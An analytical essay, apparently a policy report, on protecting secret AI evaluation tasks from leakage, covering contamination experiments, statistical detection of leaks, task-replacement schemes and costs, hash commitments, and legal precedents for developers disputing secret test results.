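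*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports a similar result for ImageNet. Models scored lower on a new set of test pictures than on the old one, but they stayed in almost the same order, and each point gained on the old set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. The paper's preferred explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. A regulator that saw a ten-point drop on fresh tasks could therefore easily be wrong to conclude that the old tasks had leaked.

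This resilience has at least two good explanations. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that image models make very similar predictions, so testing one more reveals less about the test set than testing an unrelated model would. Blum and Hardt say that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old record are in effect already using the Ladder.

The history is reassuring about leaked scores but much less informative about leaked tasks. On Kaggle, contestants did not have the hidden answers, and most trained their models on data that the organisers supplied. A company that receives a regulator's tasks through its API can do much more with them. Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Kaggle, were "deeply surprised" by how little overfitting Roelofs and colleagues found, and now consider leaks the bigger danger for generative AI.

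### How many leaked copies does it take?

Researchers can measure the effect of leaked tasks by deliberately adding them to training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* with MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test, then asked the models to write out solutions. (Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford, who led this study, is not the Joachim Schaeffer of R40 Research who tested Kimi K3.1 Pro.)

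Models that had seen 10 or fewer copies of the test did about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. Scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers changed only the wording of the problems or only the numbers.

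A single copy was still detectable, though. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the official solutions word by word. They estimated that almost all models trained on even one copy predicted the solutions better than a clean model could, however much clean text it trained on. So a leak can be detectable in a model well before it changes the score. To look for it, a regulator would need the model's word probabilities, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't give.

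Training for longer on fresh text reduced the effect of having seen copies of the test. Further training on similar problems from MATH's own practice set raised scores for models that had seen few copies but lowered them for models that had seen many, because it overwrote what they had memorised. Making the output more random also lowered scores. At a common setting, scores for models that had seen 1,000 copies fell to about a fortieth of their previous level. Long solutions were harder to recite than short ones, since one wrong step can disrupt the rest.

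This result doesn't show that 10 copies are harmless. The largest model had 344 million parameters, about 3,000 times fewer than a model with a trillion. It trained on roughly 7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of its training data. A leaked test would be a far smaller share of a leading model's pre-training text, but larger models also memorise more from each copy. The experiment can't show which effect is larger at full size.

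The study also covered leaks in pre-training, but a developer that wanted to raise a score would more likely use the tasks in post-training. Post-training uses less data and is more focused, so a few hundred tasks could have much more influence. Leading models can already solve many competition problems, so they may learn something useful from a leaked task as well as memorising it.

A private test can also lose value when models train on public tasks that closely resemble it. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a puzzle given to Gemini 3 Deep Think as plain numbers. In its reasoning, the model correctly matched the numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show that any private puzzles had leaked, because the public ones use the same colours. The ARC Prize Foundation believes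 that this familiarity helps models on the private sets too, but it couldn't determine how much, or whether developers had trained models on ARC material deliberately.

### Catching a leak with fresh tasks

A regulator can look for leaks by mixing fresh tasks into an old test. If a model does much better on the old tasks, those tasks may have leaked. If it does equally well on both, the test has probably become too easy for it.

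This comparison is very imprecise when the tests are small. With 100 old and 100 fresh tasks and a pass rate near half, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 14 points. If the leak raised scores on the old tasks by 14 points, the regulator would miss it about half the time. To distinguish a 5-point gap from chance, the regulator would need nearly 800 tasks of each kind, and about twice that many to detect such a gap four times out of five.

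On a refusal test with 200 tasks and a pass rate of 95%, chance produces gaps of up to about 6 points. A leak can add at most 5 points, because the score can't go above 100%. The test would therefore almost never reveal a leak, even though the difference between 95% and 100% could decide whether a model passes.

The fresh tasks may also be harder or easier than the old ones, as with the new ImageNet pictures. The altered coding tasks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* raised the same doubt. A regulator can avoid most of this problem by writing both sets together, for example by writing 200 tasks, picking 100 at random to use now, and keeping the other 100 in reserve. When it uses the reserve tasks a year later, any difference in difficulty will be due to chance, which the 14-point margin already covers.

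If the regulator has no such reserve, it can compare several models. Suppose a new model passes 75% of the old tasks and 50% of the fresh ones, while a model that predates the old tasks passes 40% and 38%. The fresh tasks are then probably not much harder, and the new model's 25-point gap looks suspicious. But comparing two gaps adds more noise. With 100 tasks in each group, the gaps could differ by up to about 20 points by chance, or somewhat less if the two models tend to fail the same tasks.

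Fresh tasks work best against memorised answers. They are much weaker evidence when a developer has trained the model on hundreds of similar exercises, because that training will improve its results on fresh tasks of the same style too. To detect this, the regulator would also need tasks in a different style.

### What ARC's gap can and can't show

The ARC Prize Foundation watches for a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores. It also requires open-source entries seeking a verified score to have public and semi-private scores within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

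The limits differ because the sets differ in difficulty. On ARC-AGI-1, entries should do better on the public tasks, which are easier. On ARC-AGI-2, the foundation has matched the sets closely. On ARC-AGI-3, entries should do better on the semi-private games because the public ones are harder. A leak of the semi-private games would widen that gap, and a regulator that watched only for narrowing would miss the leak.

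An entrant who hasn't cheated could also easily exceed the 3-point limit by chance. With only 120 semi-private tasks, luck can move the score of a system that solves about half of them by up to 9 points. That may be acceptable for a prize, where the foundation can investigate further, but exceeding the limit would be a poor basis for accusing a company of cheating.

### Is there a general half-life?

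None of this evidence supports a fixed half-life for secret tests, such as a year, because a half-life assumes steady decay. A leaked answer key can ruin a test in a day, and it may ruin it for one developer while leaving it sound for the others. Leaked scores reduce a test's value gradually, but the speed depends on how many results a developer gets and how detailed they are, not on how many months have passed. How quickly models outgrow a test depends on its difficulty and on the pace of AI progress.

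The ARC Prize Foundation's roughly yearly releases are a sensible precaution, but the interval isn't based on a measured rate of decay. Mathematically, 400 tasks that never leave an enclave can give at least a dozen reliable results per developer if only pass or fail is reported, so using them for three years at four models a year would be defensible. If the same tasks were sent through a developer's API that stores prompts, a cautious regulator would stop trusting them for that developer after the first run.

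## How should used tasks be replaced?

A cautious regulator stops using a task to test a developer's models once that developer's systems have received it, so the regulator needs a steady supply of new tasks. Examiners had the same problem in the 1990s, when they moved their tests from paper to computers.

### Twenty people with good memories

American universities use the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) to choose graduate students. Its owner, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), gave the paper version four times a year, with different questions each time. The computer version ran almost every day, which was too often for ETS to write a new test each time.

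In late 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 20 employees to take the computer test once each and remember what they could. Within a few weeks they had collected 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). ETS had expected its software, which adapts the test to each candidate, to give people different sets of questions. But its president, Nancy Cole, later acknowledged in a deposition that the Kaplan employees' tests had overlapped heavily. She also conceded that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage, according to *ETS and Test Cheating*, a page by FairTest, which criticises ETS.

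ETS suspended the computer test for a week and cut 80% of the test dates (Daily Bruin, 1995). It promised more pools of questions, hundreds of extra questions and more scrambling (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999*, 1995). It also sued Kaplan, which settled for $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, 1998).

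A 1995 commentary in Education Week estimated that frequent testing needs many thousands of questions, compared with fewer than 500 a year for two or three new paper tests. In a 1994 quotation collected by Elon University, a critic of ETS suggested a bank of 10,000 questions, including ones already published, because students couldn't memorise that many. A bank that size wouldn't protect an AI test, because a developer can train a model on all 10,000 questions.

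ETS also promised to show each question to a smaller share of candidates, and that idea does carry over to AI tests. Suppose a regulator has 400 tasks and picks 100 at random for each new model from the same developer. The second test will repeat about 25 tasks from the first, and the fourth will repeat about 58 from the first three. If the regulator instead records which tasks each developer has received and picks only from the rest, it can run all four tests without repeating a task.

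### One use, or one use per developer?

The strictest scheme is the single-use task, which the regulator gives once to one model and then retires. Memorizing the task can't raise a later model's score, because the task is never used again. But if five developers each release four models a year, the regulator must run 20 tests, and at 100 tasks per test it needs 2,000 new tasks a year. A stock of 400 would run out after four tests.

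A first-encounter rule requires fewer new tasks than a single-use rule because a task counts the first time each developer's systems receive it. Each developer needs four sets of 100 tasks a year, but all five can receive the same sets, so the regulator needs only 400 new tasks a year. The regulator can also compare the developers on identical tasks, which it can't do if each task is used only once.

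Scale AI adopted a version of this rule for its private leaderboards. By default, a model qualifies only if its developer has not had a model tested on the same prompts before, according to *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024). The company may make an exception for a major launch if it thinks the risk of overfitting is low, and it greys out the model's entry. Scale AI's leaderboard page states the rule without the exception. A regulator shouldn't copy the exception, because a developer has the most to gain from a high score during a major launch.

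The saving depends on developers not sharing tasks with each other and on their common suppliers, which may include cloud companies and contractors, not leaking them. The regulator can also leak tasks by accident if it uses one developer's model to grade another's answers. The grader's developer then receives the tasks, and they no longer count as new for that company.

Fixed test dates remove much of this risk. Wohnig and colleagues describe a scheme in which models register for a testing window and all take the same secret test at the same time, after which the organisers retire the tasks. Four windows a year with 100 tasks each would also require 400 new tasks. But, as with the paper GRE, a developer could not help a competitor by passing on the tasks afterwards, because the competitor would already have taken the test.

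The drawback is that a finished model might have to wait up to three months. Wohnig and colleagues wanted quick results, so their own prototype, PeerBench, scores models on request, and they accept that a new model's first score may be contaminated. A regulator deciding whether a model may go on sale has more reason to insist on fixed dates. It could keep a spare set of tasks for a release that can't wait.

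### Larger tests use up the stock faster

With 100 tasks and a pass rate near half, a score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The table assumes five developers with four releases each.

| Tasks per test | Margin near a 50% pass rate | How long 400 tasks last, used once per developer | New tasks a year, used once per developer | New tasks a year, strict single use |
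|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | Two years | 200 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 points | One year | 400 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 7 points | Six months | 800 | 4,000 |
| 400 | 5 points | Three months | 1,600 | 8,000 |

Margins are narrower for a refusal test on which most models score about 95%. With 100 tasks, the margin is about 4 points, so a result of 93% or 97% would still leave the regulator unsure whether the model meets a 95% standard.

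A regulator could save tasks by testing in two stages. Every model would get 100 tasks, and only a model that scored close to the pass mark would get another 300. If each developer had four releases a year and one needed the second stage, it would use 700 tasks a year instead of the 1,600 needed to test every release on 400. The regulator should decide beforehand what counts as close, so that nobody can accuse it of continuing until it got the result it wanted.

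### What new tasks cost

Good price data comes from the market for training tasks, which, like test tasks, consist of a prompt and a grader. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers about this market. Several agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 per task. Especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare.

Two founders of supplier companies also said that tasks sold exclusively to one customer cost four to five times as much as tasks sold to several. A regulator needs exclusivity because a supplier could otherwise sell the same task to a developer. The $200 to $2,000 range may include both kinds of sale, so the last column below shows the price if the range covers only non-exclusive tasks.

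| Scheme | New tasks a year | At $200 to $2,000 each | If exclusivity costs four to five times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per developer, or four fixed test dates | 400 | $80,000 to $800,000 | $320,000 to $4 million |
| Strict single use | 2,000 | $400,000 to $4 million | $1.6 million to $20 million |

The US centre has a total budget of $10 million a year. It could afford the first scheme at most of these prices, but strict single use could cost twice that.

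The cheapest tasks may also be badly checked. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates what it cost to review GDPval, a test with 30 tasks from each of 44 occupations. About five people reviewed each task. If each reviewer spent 109 minutes per task and earned the normal wage for the occupation, the total was $566,296, or about $430 per task. The estimate is rough because 109 minutes is how long people took to review a model's answer, not a new task. It also leaves out the cost of writing the tasks, so the full cost of producing them was probably higher.

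Too little review can ruin a test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. A regulator that has to replace 2,000 tasks a year will face much more pressure to hurry than one that has to replace 400.

### Replacing only part of a test

A regulator that replaces 25 of its 100 tasks before each developer's next release needs only about 100 new tasks a year. But the developer's systems have already received the other 75, and a score on the 25 new tasks alone has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Partial replacement is therefore a good way to look for signs of a leak, but a poor basis for approving a model.

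*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, publishes 150 of its 1,490 tasks and keeps the rest private. Its organisers plan to move private tasks into the public set from time to time and retire old public ones. This keeps the published examples up to date, but several developers' systems may have received a private task many times before it is published. A regulator would do better to retire tasks based on who has received them than on a schedule.

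A regulator could also copy the ARC Prize Foundation's public, semi-private and fully private tiers, and add a reserve set that no model has received. A task could move from the reserve to the semi-private tier and then to the public tier, but not back.

Dividing tasks into tiers stops one careless test from exposing all the tasks, but it doesn't make a task safe to reuse. If a closed model is available only through an API, sending it a fully private task makes that task semi-private. The regulator therefore needs enough fully private tasks in reserve to last until it can write more, and the size of that reserve matters more than the number of tiers.

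### Writing tasks late, or by machine

A regulator can also write the test after the developer has fixed the model's weights, so that none of the new tasks can be in the training data. Sculley and colleagues favour AI competitions partly because the competitions continually supply new problems in this way.

However, the writers would know which model they were testing and could choose tasks to help or hurt it. The rush before a release would also leave less time to check the tasks. The method protects the test for only one model, because the developer can use everything it received to train the next one. It is most useful for a small extra set of tasks, written by people who don't know which model will take them.

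Software can produce new tasks much more cheaply by filling in templates. In the waterworks task, it could change the valve names, passwords and network addresses. With 20 options for each, one template gives 8,000 versions. Truong and colleagues note that some private tests use questions generated this way, so that each question a model receives is new.

AI models can also write more varied tasks. *EnactToM* (2026) used them to create a test of whether agents can keep track of what other agents know. Generating each task cost $0.74, but most tasks failed the automatic checks or the later selection, so each usable one cost $9.70. At that price, 2,000 tasks would cost less than $20,000. But if the regulator used a developer's API to write them, the developer would receive the test before anyone ran it.

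Templates work well against a model that has only memorised answers, but they fail once a model has learned how to solve the template. If every version of the waterworks has the same flaw, a model that has practised on a few can solve the thousands of others.

Developers can generate tasks too. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could ask a model to invent puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover nearly everything in a hidden set of the same kind. The foundation believes something like this has happened to both tests, whether or not developers intended it. If so, replacing the hidden puzzles with new ones of the same kind would have done little to help.

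### A new version every year

The foundation responds by changing the test itself. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 just a year later, in March 2026. The third version uses games instead of grid puzzles, so practice on the old format should help less. The foundation also deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones.

Making a new test format takes a lot of work. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), human designers made hundreds of games by hand. The foundation set up a game studio, where each developer usually worked on three or four games at once. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game was included in the test only if at least two of them finished it.

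Even so, the new version was useful for less than a year. When it came out, the leading models scored 0.5% or less. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with a basic setup, and 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A regulator with a yearly schedule would have had no useful version of this test for the following six months. Regulators should start work on a harder version when scores begin to climb, rather than wait for the next planned release.

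Replacing tasks also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, because even careful designers can misjudge how hard the new tasks are. The ARC Prize Foundation meant its public games to be easier than the hidden ones, but its testing policy now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. School examiners often link two tests by repeating a few old questions, but a developer may have learned those. A regulator could instead keep several open-weight models on its own computers and run both the old and the new tasks on them without exposing any of them. If those models average 40% on the old tasks and 35% on the new ones, the new set is probably about 5 points harder for models of similar ability. This works less well for a leading model far stronger than the open ones. Drawing both sets at random from one large batch of tasks is better still, until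 the batch runs out.

### Long agent tasks and dangerous ones

The calculations above assume that a regulator can always order another hundred tasks. This assumption is hardest to meet when each task takes an expert a day or more. METR uses over a hundred software tasks to measure how long a task AI agents can complete, and it pays experts to attempt most of them to learn how long each takes a person. If three experts at $100 an hour each spent 16 hours on a task, their time alone would cost $4,800, or $480,000 for 100 tasks.

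Such tasks also quickly become too easy. METR had recently enlarged its collection, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger one as nearly saturated. By May 2026 its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

A small set of tasks is easier to target. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR's result for tasks of a few hours depends on very few tasks, and that a paper describes the topic of each candidate task. The post explains how a developer could commission similar exercises without seeing the originals, but doesn't establish that anyone has done so. A regulator with only a few long tasks should be careful about publishing even one-line descriptions of them.

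Long tests can also waste tasks. METR runs each task six times and often has to restart because its software or a task breaks. Under a first-encounter rule, all six runs have to be part of one test, since the developer has the task after the first run. METR also sets up each new model on a small separate group of tasks before the main test. A regulator could use retired tasks for this, to find technical faults before giving the agent any fresh tasks.

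The simulated computer systems in which agents work can cost more than the tasks. Barber and Denain cite a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a copy of a website costs about $20,000. One person they interviewed gave a figure of about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost. But if several tasks hide different flaws in the same simulated waterworks, the developer may learn enough from the first task to prepare for the rest, because the agent explores the whole system as it works.

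Variants with the same solution make worse replacements. Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks, five variants for each of 20 flaws, and a model that can exploit a flaw solves all five of its variants. The test then gives about as much information as 20 separate tasks, and its margin of error near a 50% pass rate is 22 percentage points, compared with 10 for 100 separate tasks. Once a developer's systems have received one variant, the regulator should treat the other four as used too.

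The ARC Prize Foundation checks whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games are probably too alike. For a hacking or biology test, a regulator could show an expert the solution to one task and see whether the expert then solves the next much faster.

Tasks on dangerous biology are also hard to replace because few people have both the expertise and the clearance to write them. Suppose a regulator has only 40 tasks. If it gives each developer ten new ones per release, the score has a margin of about 30 points near a 50% pass rate and is almost useless. If it runs all 40 every time in a government facility or a well-designed enclave, the margin is about 15 points and the developer never receives the text. For tests like this, a regulator should spend its money on protecting the tasks before replacing them. It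 could also begin with harmless questions on ordinary laboratory work and use the dangerous set only on models that do well.

### Proving that nobody changed the tasks

A secret test leaves developers and the public unsure whether officials changed the tasks or the pass mark after seeing the results. A regulator can settle this with a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that identifies software in an enclave.

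Before the test, the regulator puts the tasks, grading rules and pass mark into a file. It adds a long random number, computes the file's fingerprint and publishes only the fingerprint, which is typically a string of 64 characters. Nobody can work backwards from it to the tasks. When the regulator retires the tasks, it publishes the whole file, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint. If an official has changed even a comma, the new fingerprint won't match the published one. Without the random number, somebody who guessed the exact wording could check the guess by computing its fingerprint.

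PeerBench uses the same method. Authors commit to their tasks and scoring programs at the start, and the organisers publish everything, including the models' answers, once the tasks are retired. With fixed test dates, a regulator could publish everything within days of each test, since every developer would already have taken it. Publication would also expose bad tasks, such as those with a wrong answer key.

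A dishonest regulator could publish fingerprints for three different tests and later reveal only the one that suited it. To prevent this, regulators should publish one numbered fingerprint for each test date and eventually account for every number.

The fingerprint also can't prove that the regulator sent the model the tasks in the file. The developer could normally check its logs, but it has none under zero data retention. It could keep only a fingerprint of each assignment it receives and later compare these with fingerprints of the published tasks.

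None of this works for the public if the tasks are too dangerous to publish. Only someone who has the file can check its fingerprint, and publishing questions and answers about nerve agents would help anyone who wanted to make them.

If the regulator gives each task its own fingerprint and random number, it can release the harmless tasks and withhold the rest. Reviewers with security clearance could check a sample of the withheld tasks. A public lottery should choose the sample, so that the regulator can't steer the reviewers away from a task it has changed. If the regulator had altered 20 of 100 withheld tasks, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The same reviewers could examine the tasks if a developer disputed its result.

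## What may a developer see when it disputes a secret result?

A published fingerprint can prove that nobody changed a test, but the test may have been wrong from the start. A developer that loses permission to sell a model will want to check the test for mistakes, and to do that it must see some of what the regulator wants to keep secret.

A task can be ambiguous or wrong, like the FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI had to correct. The grading can be faulty, as when a script records a success that never happened. The regulator may have set up the model badly, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the setup can matter far more than a few wrong answers. The score may also be so close to the threshold that chance determined the result.

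A developer can also accept the score and dispute its meaning. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind tests of dangerous abilities. One is that the test tasks are a good substitute for the real danger. A developer might object that breaking into a simulated waterworks is much easier than breaking into a real one. To argue this, the developer needs a good description of the tasks but not the tasks themselves. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify such assumptions when they use a test to argue that a model is safe. A regulator could do the same for its own tests, so that some of these arguments would happen before anyone has a result to defend.

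They also assume that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. If the testers haven't, the model will look safer than it is, and its developer will have no reason to appeal. Appeals will therefore mostly correct errors that hurt developers, unless reviewers also look for errors that helped developers.

### Sixty-two out of a hundred

Suppose a secret test has 100 hacking tasks that a model sold to the public should not be able to do, and a model that completes 60 or more faces restrictions. A new model completes 62. Ten of the 100 tasks involve industrial control systems, such as those that run waterworks, and the regulator's records show that the model completed nine of them.

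But the simulator has a fault. It restarts every hour with the valves open, and the test script counts any open valve as a break-in. In five of the nine "successes", the model had made no progress when the simulator restarted. The model actually completed 57 tasks, so the restrictions should not apply.

If the developer receives only the score, it cannot find this fault. If it receives the full transcripts, it will probably notice that the valves opened while the agent was doing something else. But it will also have read the tasks, so the regulator can no longer rely on them to test that company's models.

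How much a regulator reveals by showing the transcripts depends on how it ran the test. If it used the developer's API and the developer stored the traffic, the developer already has most of the transcripts, and the main secret left is the test script. If the test ran in a secure enclave, the developer may have no record of it. Better protection for the tasks therefore makes it harder for a developer to check a result by itself, which strengthens its case for a formal right of review.

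The developer needs to find only three errors to bring its score down from 62 to 59, and it will look for them among the 62 successes. A fair review also has to check the 38 failures. If the script wrongly marked four real break-ins as failures, the corrected total would be 63 and the restrictions should stand.

Luck remains a problem even when every task is graded correctly. With 100 tasks, a score of 62% has a margin of error of about 9.5 points either way. A model with a true success rate of 57% would score 60% or more about three times in ten.

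Whether that is a good ground for appeal depends on the rule. If the regulator restricts a model only when it is confident that the model is above 60%, it needs about 69 successes before it can act. If it clears a model only when it is confident that the model is below 60%, it will restrict any model with 52 or more. (Both figures allow a 5% risk of error for a model exactly at the threshold.) When the result is uncertain, the first rule favors the developer and the second favors the public, so the second is easier to defend for abilities that could get many people killed. The regulator should publish its chosen rule before the test, or every score from 52 to 68 will be open to argument.

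### What American courts have decided about secret tests and scores

No court appears to have ruled on what a developer may see of a secret government test. The closest guidance comes from American cases about teachers, power workers, wind farms and DNA.

The Houston school district rated teachers partly with a statistical model that estimated how much each one had raised pupils' test results. The software company SAS produced the scores and kept its method secret, even from the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether the district could use these scores to dismiss teachers. The district admitted that it didn't check the scores and that teachers couldn't reproduce them. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite seeing more of the code than a teacher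 could. The district would not promptly correct a known mistake, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone.

The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court held that this had denied them a fair hearing. The Houston judge agreed that teachers had a similar right to check their scores and let their claim of unfair procedure go forward.

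The district and the union settled in October 2017, before a final ruling, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers who couldn't independently test or challenge the scores.

The judge thought the right remedy was to stop the district from using the scores for such serious decisions, and he did not suggest that SAS should reveal its secrets. If a court treated an AI test the same way, a regulator that refused all access could keep its tasks secret but lose the power to act on the results. The judge also rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A developer might therefore have a better chance arguing that it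 couldn't check the result than arguing that the test was poor.

The Supreme Court was more sympathetic to secrecy in a 1979 case about the Detroit Edison power company. Ten employees applied for six technical jobs, and the company rejected them all because none reached the required score on its aptitude tests. Their union asked to see the questions and answer sheets, but the company refused because anyone who saw the questions could prepare for them. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, ordered the company to give the papers directly to the union, with limits on how the union could use them.

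The Supreme Court overturned that order, reasoning in its opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) that such limits are "only as effective as the sanctions available to enforce them". The union had not been a party to the court case over the order, so a judge might have been unable to punish it for a leak. The case then returned to the lower court, the Sixth Circuit, which refused in *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company* to enforce the direct handover.

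But the company had already given the union its validation studies, an outside consultant's report, sample questions, scoring details and the applicants' scores without their names. It had also offered to give the tests and answer sheets to a psychologist of the union's choice, who would have to keep them secret. The case supports sending a secret test to an independent expert much more clearly than it supports showing it to nobody.

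National security can limit how much of the government's evidence a company sees. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a military site. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman 2014) explains that a federal appeals court found the procedure unfair. The government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the President acted, but it did not have to disclose classified evidence. The court ruled only on the procedure because the law exempts the President's findings in such cases from judicial review (Judge Henderson's opinion in *Ralls v CFIUS*, 2014).

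Because of the ruling, the government handed over a large amount of unclassified evidence and withheld only parts of two documents as privileged, according to Mondaq's *US government produces unclassified documents in litigation*.

Ralls won largely because it already owned the companies and so had property to lose. A developer whose model is already on sale would therefore have a stronger claim than one still waiting for permission. A regulator might also respond to the ruling by classifying more than it needs to, including tests of whether a model treats job applicants fairly, which don't deserve the secrecy that a question about nerve agents may.

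### When access is too limited to be useful

A regulator can also offer access on terms that make a real check impossible. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2021) concerns TrueAllele, a program that estimates the likelihood that a person's DNA is part of a mixed sample. Prosecutors used it to connect Pickett to a gun and a ski mask after a fatal shooting. His lawyers wanted their expert to examine the program's source code, which its maker, Cybergenetics, treated as a trade secret.

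Cybergenetics offered to let the expert read the code under supervision and video surveillance, with only pen and paper for notes. Any breach would automatically cost $1 million. The code had about 170,000 lines, and the company's co-founder estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The expert also wanted to run the code and consult specialists in other fields, which the terms did not allow.

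The court ruled that Pickett's lawyers had shown a specific need for the code and should have it under a reasonable protective order. It left the details to the trial judge, but criticised the limits on notes and found no case that supported such a large automatic penalty. For an AI test, this suggests letting the expert rerun the grading script, because reading the script may not reveal a fault that appears only after an hour of running.

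Errors that reviewers had found in other forensic software, including a breathalyser and two rival DNA programs, also influenced the court. The maker of one of these programs, STRmix (2021), disputes some claims about its product in the case's briefs. Eighteen other courts had refused requests to examine TrueAllele's code. A company facing a sales restriction also has a weaker claim to secret evidence than a defendant facing prison, so a developer can't assume it would get the same access.

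### What Europe's rules allow

The EU has procedural rules for disputes between AI developers and the European Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers the Commission's evaluations of general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act and proceedings that may lead to a fine. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

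When the Commission believes that a developer has broken the law, it sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can ask for every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. It has at least 21 days to reply in writing. A small group of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the documents on the Commission's file without redactions, but they may not tell the company what those documents contain.

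These rules don't clearly settle who may read a secret test. The right of access excludes the Commission's internal documents and confidential information, which could include tasks that its AI Office wrote. If so, even the outside experts might not see those tasks. The Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove its case.

Tasks from a contractor could fall under a different rule. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from the outside advisers after weighing the developer's right to respond against the harm to whoever submitted the document. That rule suits a rival company's business plans better than test tasks, because the main harm from leaked tasks falls on the regulator and the public. A supplier that gives the Commission tasks voluntarily also agrees that the developer's advisers may see them. Whether the advisers can review a task could therefore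 depend on who wrote it rather than on how dangerous or fair it is.

The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the test. This protects the tasks but leaves the developer without its own transcripts, so the developer in the worked example would depend entirely on the file.

A developer could also lose weeks of sales before anyone on its side sees the evidence. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of a violation and sees a risk of serious damage. But the developer gets access to the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. The detailed access rules cover only proceedings that may end in a fine, so a developer that faces only an order to restrict its model might have to rely on the general right in EU law to see its own file, which also has exceptions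 for secrecy.

The Commission plans similar rules for some finished products. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft covering AI systems in very large online platforms and systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Companies would again see the confidential parts of the file only through outside advisers. Consultation on the draft closed on 9 November.

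Apparently, no developer has yet disputed a secret test under Europe's rules. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Neither step is a penalty based on unpublished test results. The closest known example is still the case of the Chinese company that failed its chatbot exam without learning why.

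### How a protective order works

A court or tribunal can issue a protective order, which lets named people see confidential evidence and penalizes them if they misuse it. When the evidence is too sensitive for the company itself, the tribunal can limit access to cleared counsel, who are lawyers approved to see secret evidence that their own client may not see.

The developer first names the people it wants to have access, perhaps two lawyers and a technical expert. The EU requires companies to give the Commission these names in advance and excludes the company's own employees. For tasks about weapons, the regulator would probably also require security clearances, which can take months, so it should approve a pool of lawyers and experts before any dispute begins.

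Everyone given access signs the terms, promising to use the material only for this dispute and to discuss it only with others who have signed. In Pickett's case, the defence proposed excluding anyone with a commercial interest in competing software.

The group then reads the evidence. The EU allows electronic access or a visit to the Commission's premises. For a secret test, a room at the regulator's office is safer because nobody has to send copies anywhere. The room should have an offline computer with the transcripts, the grading scripts and the software needed to rerun them. The reviewers should be able to type notes and store them there. The regulator can log which files they open but should not read their notes, which would reveal the developer's legal strategy.

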